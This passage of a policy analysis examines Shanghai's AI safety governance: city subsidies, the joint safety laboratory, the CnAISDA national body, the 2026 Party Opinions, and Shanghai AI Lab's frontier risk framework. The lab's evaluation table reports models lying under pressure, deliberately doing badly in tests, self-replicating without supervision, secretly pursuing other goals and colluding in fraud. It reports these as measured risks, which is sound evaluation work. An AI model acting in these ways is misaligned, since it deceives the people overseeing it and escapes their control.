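The China AI Safety and Development Association, China's nearest equivalent to a national safety institute, also took a different form from the one Concordia had imagined. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes its creation. The founding members include universities, think tanks and state-backed laboratories, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. Shanghai AI Lab is among them, so an institution in the city did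 contribute to the national body. However, the association brought together existing organisations and did not grow out of a municipal testing centre.

By 2026 several national testing efforts were under way. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, invited companies to register for a new round of safety and security assessments (*CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, in the newsletter ChinAI). In July the authorities began building a safety benchmark for AI models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) gives data leaks and hallucinations, neither of which is a frontier risk, as examples of the problems the benchmark addresses.

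Concordia was therefore right to expect that China would want more national capacity for testing models. Its suggestion about how this would happen has proved less accurate, since ministries, national committees and bodies close to them run the main efforts. If a city is now piloting a testing centre for others to copy, Beijing may be the better candidate. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026) announced such a centre in March 2026, although "data and AI security" could again mean something quite different from frontier safety.

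Shanghai's clearest influence on national testing is through Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, who in 2026 became chair of a national group on AI safety standards. The group's vice-chairs come from cybersecurity, police and industry bodies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that at the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising each other's evaluation results. A few days later, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity standards published its priorities for the year, which included the safety of AI agents and "guardrails" for AI systems. Work in both areas could help address severe risks if the eventual standards contain tests for them.

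## Do Shanghai's money and institutions reach frontier safety?

Most of Shanghai's support for its AI industry is for computing, models and applications. The strongest frontier safety work in the city comes from Shanghai AI Lab. The municipal government helps fund the lab but does not ask it to do this work in any of the city policies discussed here.

Four tests help distinguish a safety programme from a passing mention of safety: whether it names a frontier risk, gives someone a duty, has funding, and has led to published results. The table applies them to the main programmes since 2024. Of these, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a national body and the Shanghai Declaration is a diplomatic statement from the 2024 WAIC, so neither is a city programme.

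| Programme | Frontier risk named? | Duty? | Money? | Published results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City AI safety and governance laboratory (2024) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None found |
| Shanghai Declaration (2024) | Yes, misuse by hackers and terrorists | No | No | Not applicable |
| CnAISDA (2025) | Yes | None on developers | No budget of its own in late 2025 | No evaluations of its own |
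| 2025 subsidy measures | No | No | Yes, with "security governance" as one eligible purpose | None found on safety |
| Shanghai AI Lab's framework and evaluations (2025–2026) | Yes | No | Indirectly, through the lab's city funding | Yes |
| 2026 Opinions | Alignment, but no specific severe harm | Yes, on officials | No sum in published commentaries | Too early |

### What the 2025 subsidies pay for

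The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025) lists 600 million yuan in vouchers for renting computing power, 300 million for using other companies' models and 100 million for buying training data. A voucher can cover up to 30 per cent of a computing bill or half of a model contract. The city will also contribute up to 50 million yuan each to projects in fields such as chips, robotics and brain-computer interfaces, and to projects that use AI for scientific research.

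Only one of the twelve items mentions safety or security. It offers funding to industry service platforms, whose possible purposes include "security governance", shared research, testing and evaluation, pilot trials and support for the wider industry. These platforms can receive up to half of what they invest, to a maximum of 20 million yuan. Under the same item, leading scientists who found a new AI research institution can receive up to 500 million yuan over three to five years.

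The ceiling for a new research institution is 25 times the ceiling for a security platform, but this is weak evidence of the city's priorities. A ceiling limits what one recipient can get, not the total the city sets aside, and only the vouchers have stated totals. Shanghai could support ten security platforms and no new institution, or no security platforms at all. A research institution also has to pay for staff and equipment over several years, and it could work on safety itself. Under this item, no security platform can get more than 20 million yuan, whatever risk it works on.

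"Security governance" doesn't have to mean frontier safety either. The phrase probably translates 安全治理, which begins with *anquan*, so a platform for preventing data leaks or filtering illegal content could presumably qualify. The city already runs a service roughly like this at Model Speed Space, its incubator for large model companies. According to Kankan News's *贡献“上海方案” 以AI之力促全球普惠向善* (2026), a compliance centre there helps companies with everything from data security to registering their algorithms. This is useful to start-ups, but mostly for meeting existing national rules.

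Even policies labelled "governance" can be industrial policy. In its account of 2025, the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality appears to list the subsidy measures under a heading about improving the governance system, along with plans for cloud computing, robots and AI in manufacturing.

Shanghai's rewards for open-source AI are a missed opportunity to encourage checks for dangerous capabilities. The city offers up to 5 million yuan for open models and datasets with many downloads, excellent performance and wide influence, but the published criteria do not include such a check. These checks are most useful before release because a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. Safety is also missing from the headline targets in the city's December 2024 AI plan, which were more than 100 exaflops of computing capacity, about 50 open industry datasets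 and three to five incubators by the end of 2025.

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, Johnson (2025) argues that China's leaders are pursuing advanced general models and the spread of AI through the economy as two parts of one strategy. Johnson's evidence includes a notice on AGI innovation that Shanghai issued in April 2025, which covered robots and other "embodied" AI, AI for science, spatial and group intelligence, and systems modelled on the brain. Johnson expects the government to keep advanced AI "safe, reliable, and controllable", but in a sense shaped by the Party's concern with internal security.

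The subsidies fit this account well, since they pay for both research and adoption. But Johnson's case for Shanghai relies on a single notice. It is dated 21 April, a few days before Xinhua reported Xi Jinping's call to seize the initiative in AI, so it is poor evidence that the city was responding to that call. The subfields in the notice are also so varied that "AGI" may have been little more than a label for new kinds of AI.

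### The safety laboratory and the testing centre

In July 2024 the city and Shanghai AI Lab announced a joint AI safety and governance laboratory. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 paper by Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest, speculated that the laboratory might be a bid to become China's official AI safety institute. By early 2025 Concordia AI had found no news of the laboratory's activity, and a later search found none either.

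Beijing's equivalent seems to have done more. Singer and colleagues report that it works like a safety institute for the city and appears to evaluate Chinese models. However, the lack of news about the Shanghai laboratory does not prove it is inactive, because its partners could be publishing under their own names.

The partners had worked together before. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* mentions a guide to evaluating the safety of multimodal models, which handle images or other media as well as text. Shanghai's cyberspace administration proposed it, and the drafters included Shanghai AI Lab, the city's information security testing centre and a research institute of the police ministry. This is a rare case of a city agency asking for work on model safety, but very little is public about which risks the guide covers.

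The same paper suggests that the testing centre in the 2023 large model measures may have opened after all. In July 2023 Shanghai AI Lab and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology set up a centre for large model testing, verification and collaborative innovation. That autumn the city promised to build a centre with almost the same name, so it probably meant to expand the existing one. Elmgren and Guest thought the joint centre existed mainly to promote large models, particularly in Shanghai, and saw little focus on safety. Its five areas of work were evaluating capabilities, writing standards, serving the industry, model governance, and matching software to hardware.

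### What Shanghai AI Lab tested

Shanghai AI Lab opened in 2020 to support China's AI industry and produce original research. Safety is not its stated focus, but in a January 2024 paper its researchers tested models for some severe risks, such as helping users synthesise dangerous compounds or write hacking tools. Zhou Bowen, its director, later argued for an "AI-45° Law", under which safety should advance as fast as capability, like a line rising at 45 degrees on a graph.

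In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. The lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied it the same month. For each risk, evaluators ask where a model is deployed, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's capabilities would make the harm possible. For a biological attack, for example, they would consider who could get access to the model and how much it could help them with laboratory work.

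This analysis leads to two thresholds. A red line marks an intolerable outcome, and a yellow line marks a concrete scenario that could lead to one. Developers can deploy a model in the green zone as long as they monitor it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model reaches the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until the risk falls.

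The lab tested 18 models available by 10 July 2025, from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI.

| Risk area | Main tasks or behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers; turning a vulnerability into a working attack | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical | Correcting laboratory protocols; answering or refusing questions about hazards | The lab could not rule out yellow for most models |
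| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models | Most models in yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly in tests | Most in green, some reasoning models in yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Secretly pursuing a different goal during AI development | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most in green, some reasoning models in yellow |
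| Collusion | Several AI agents committing fraud together | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line, but newer models tended to score worse on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. The biological and chemical result is also less reassuring than it looks in a summary, because the lab said more detailed study was needed before it could make further claims.

None of the 18 models evaluated came from the lab or from MiniMax or StepFun, two of Shanghai's leading model companies. The lab chose models of different sizes and types from a range of developers, so there is no reason to suspect that it was protecting local firms. But the evaluation did not show whether models built in Shanghai were safe.

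The 2026 version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* covers five of the areas again. The lab used more complex cyber scenarios, studied how agents can go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools, and tested ways of reducing the risks. It left out biological and chemical risks, the area with the most important open question from 2025.

In August 2026 Concordia AI reported that the risk indices on its own monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, so the 2025 results cannot be used to judge the safety of current models.

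These evaluations name specific frontier risks and report results, so they go much further than anything in the city's policies, but they do not bind anyone. If the lab placed a company's model in the red zone, the framework would call for a suspension but would give the lab no power to impose one.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) called the framework and evaluations a significant step forward for China. It also judged that Chinese work in this area was much less developed than work in the United States and Britain, and that frontier safety was a lower priority than growth. The article draws largely on an earlier paper by the same authors, almost certainly the one by Singer, Elmgren and Guest. Elmgren and Guest also wrote *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, so these three favourable but cautious assessments probably come from much the same people.

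### How much credit belongs to the city

Shanghai's government helps fund the lab, and it may deserve some credit for tolerating research that could one day show that a developer should stop. It has also sought the lab's advice, as when Zhou lectured to the Party committee. But Elmgren and Guest think the lab may receive national money too. They also don't say how much of its city funding goes to safety, so that funding can't all be assumed to support safety work.

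Much of the method came from abroad. AI Frontiers notes that the lab used Inspect, the British AI Safety Institute's evaluation software. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the results as a sign that Chinese evaluations were converging with American and British ones. Concordia's part in the framework does not depend on Shanghai either. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) did similar work with Z.AI, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

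Shanghai's interest in governance also comes partly from the central leadership. According to CGAIG, Xi visited in April 2025 and urged the city to take the lead in every aspect of AI development and governance. Most likely, Shanghai created and funded a lab where safety research could grow, while the lab's leaders and their partners decided what to study.

CnAISDA is even harder to credit to Shanghai. Singer and colleagues describe new bodies in Beijing and Shanghai that appeared to be competing to become the national safety institute. In February 2025 China instead launched CnAISDA as a network of existing institutions, which avoided choosing between them. The Shanghai Qizhi Institute co-hosted the launch in Paris, but CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

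The association's founding document calls for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. Yet Singer and colleagues found that its main function was to represent China in international discussions, and that it did not seem equipped to test models. They suspect the government backed it largely to take part in global governance. By late 2025, according to AI Frontiers, it still had no dedicated staff or budget. At that year's WAIC, Chinese developers renewed their voluntary safety commitments under its name and added slightly more on frontier risks, but DeepSeek, which had signed the original version, was absent.

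### The 2026 Opinions

The Party committee's Opinions of July 2026 go further on safety than the city's funding policies. Zhao Caijing (2026), in *以高水平安全治理建设人工智能发展和治理创新高地*, describes plans for research on aligning algorithms with values and constraining how models behave, to reduce the risks from abilities that emerge unpredictably. The city is also to develop safety measures for testing large models and agents, and to set up monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. The 2023 large model measures included neither alignment nor early warning.

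Zhao, a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, was writing for the city's propaganda bulletin. Zhao gives bias, misinformation and conflicts of values as examples of risks, and lists government services, medicine and finance as high-risk fields. Supervision built around such fields could easily miss a general-purpose model that helps someone make a pathogen, because the danger comes from the model's capabilities rather than the industry that uses it.

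The Opinions also provide for tiered supervision, which the 2022 Regulation had already introduced. Yicai reported that on 25 August 2026 Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary, was still calling for officials to establish and improve such a system. This suggests that the tiers were probably incomplete at best four years after the Regulation, which supports Zhang's criticism that the city had left them undefined. Chen listed safety fifth among six areas of work, after research, applications, the business environment and talent.

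Searches found no analysis of the Opinions from outside Shanghai. Gu Jie, a colleague of Zhao's, explains how basic research, computing, data and applications should reinforce one another, but does not discuss safety research. Xu Limei and Li Xianli, writing in the Party newspaper *Jiefang Daily*, name data security and the ethics of algorithms as the new problems. None of the three essays, including Zhao's, mentions a sum of money for safety.

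Gao Qiqi argues in Shanghai Observer that development must come first. The argument rests on Marxist theory, in which a society's productive forces shape its relations of production. Gao counts AI governance among those relations, and concludes that a country without strong AI has little basis for taking part in governance. As evidence, Gao cites Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which gave China a stronger voice by catching up with the leading models. This is a plausible account of diplomatic influence. It does not follow that a city should wait for better models before studying their risks, and Gao also writes that good governance is a precondition for healthy development.

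Gao's claim that governance research improves models matters more for funding. If it is right, a city that only wants better AI still has a reason to pay for some safety work. The evidence is thin because it comes from one company, Anthropic, and Gao says only that the case "partly demonstrates" the point. The claim also fits some kinds of safety work much better than others. Research into how models work internally may well help developers improve them, but refusing requests about pathogens or suspending a model in the red zone does not. Gao's argument therefore gives Shanghai little reason to support safety measures that slow development.

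Lu Chuanying, of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, had noticed the same order of priorities two years earlier. In *Shanghai to Promote Safe AI Development, Become Leading Hub*, Jin and Qian (2024) reported Lu as saying that the 2024 Shanghai Declaration put industry development before security, and that this was rare among AI initiatives. Concordia AI pointed out that the declaration does call for preventing hackers and terrorists from using AI. But it is a diplomatic text and does not make anyone in Shanghai responsible for doing so.

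National policy may be changing faster than the city's. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* collects several specialists' assessments of the speech Xi gave at WAIC a week before the plenum. They discuss Xi and the central government, but not Shanghai's policies. Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, said the speech contained Xi's first known reference to loss of control specifically over AI. She doubted that this showed concern about alignment as the international safety community understands it, because Chinese officials also use "controllable" to mean political control, cybersecurity or reliance on domestic technology.

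Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, noted that Xi gave prominence to AI risks and the need for early warning. She thought Chinese leaders were taking the safety of general-purpose models more seriously because those models were approaching the frontier, but that it was not yet clear whether they would act. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, another consultancy, expected more capability testing before release and stricter rules on what developers could publish.

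Chen told officials in August that Xi's speech should guide the city's work, so the speech's warnings could still influence how Shanghai carries out the Opinions. So far the local commentaries repeat the slogan "safe and controllable" but do not mention loss of control.
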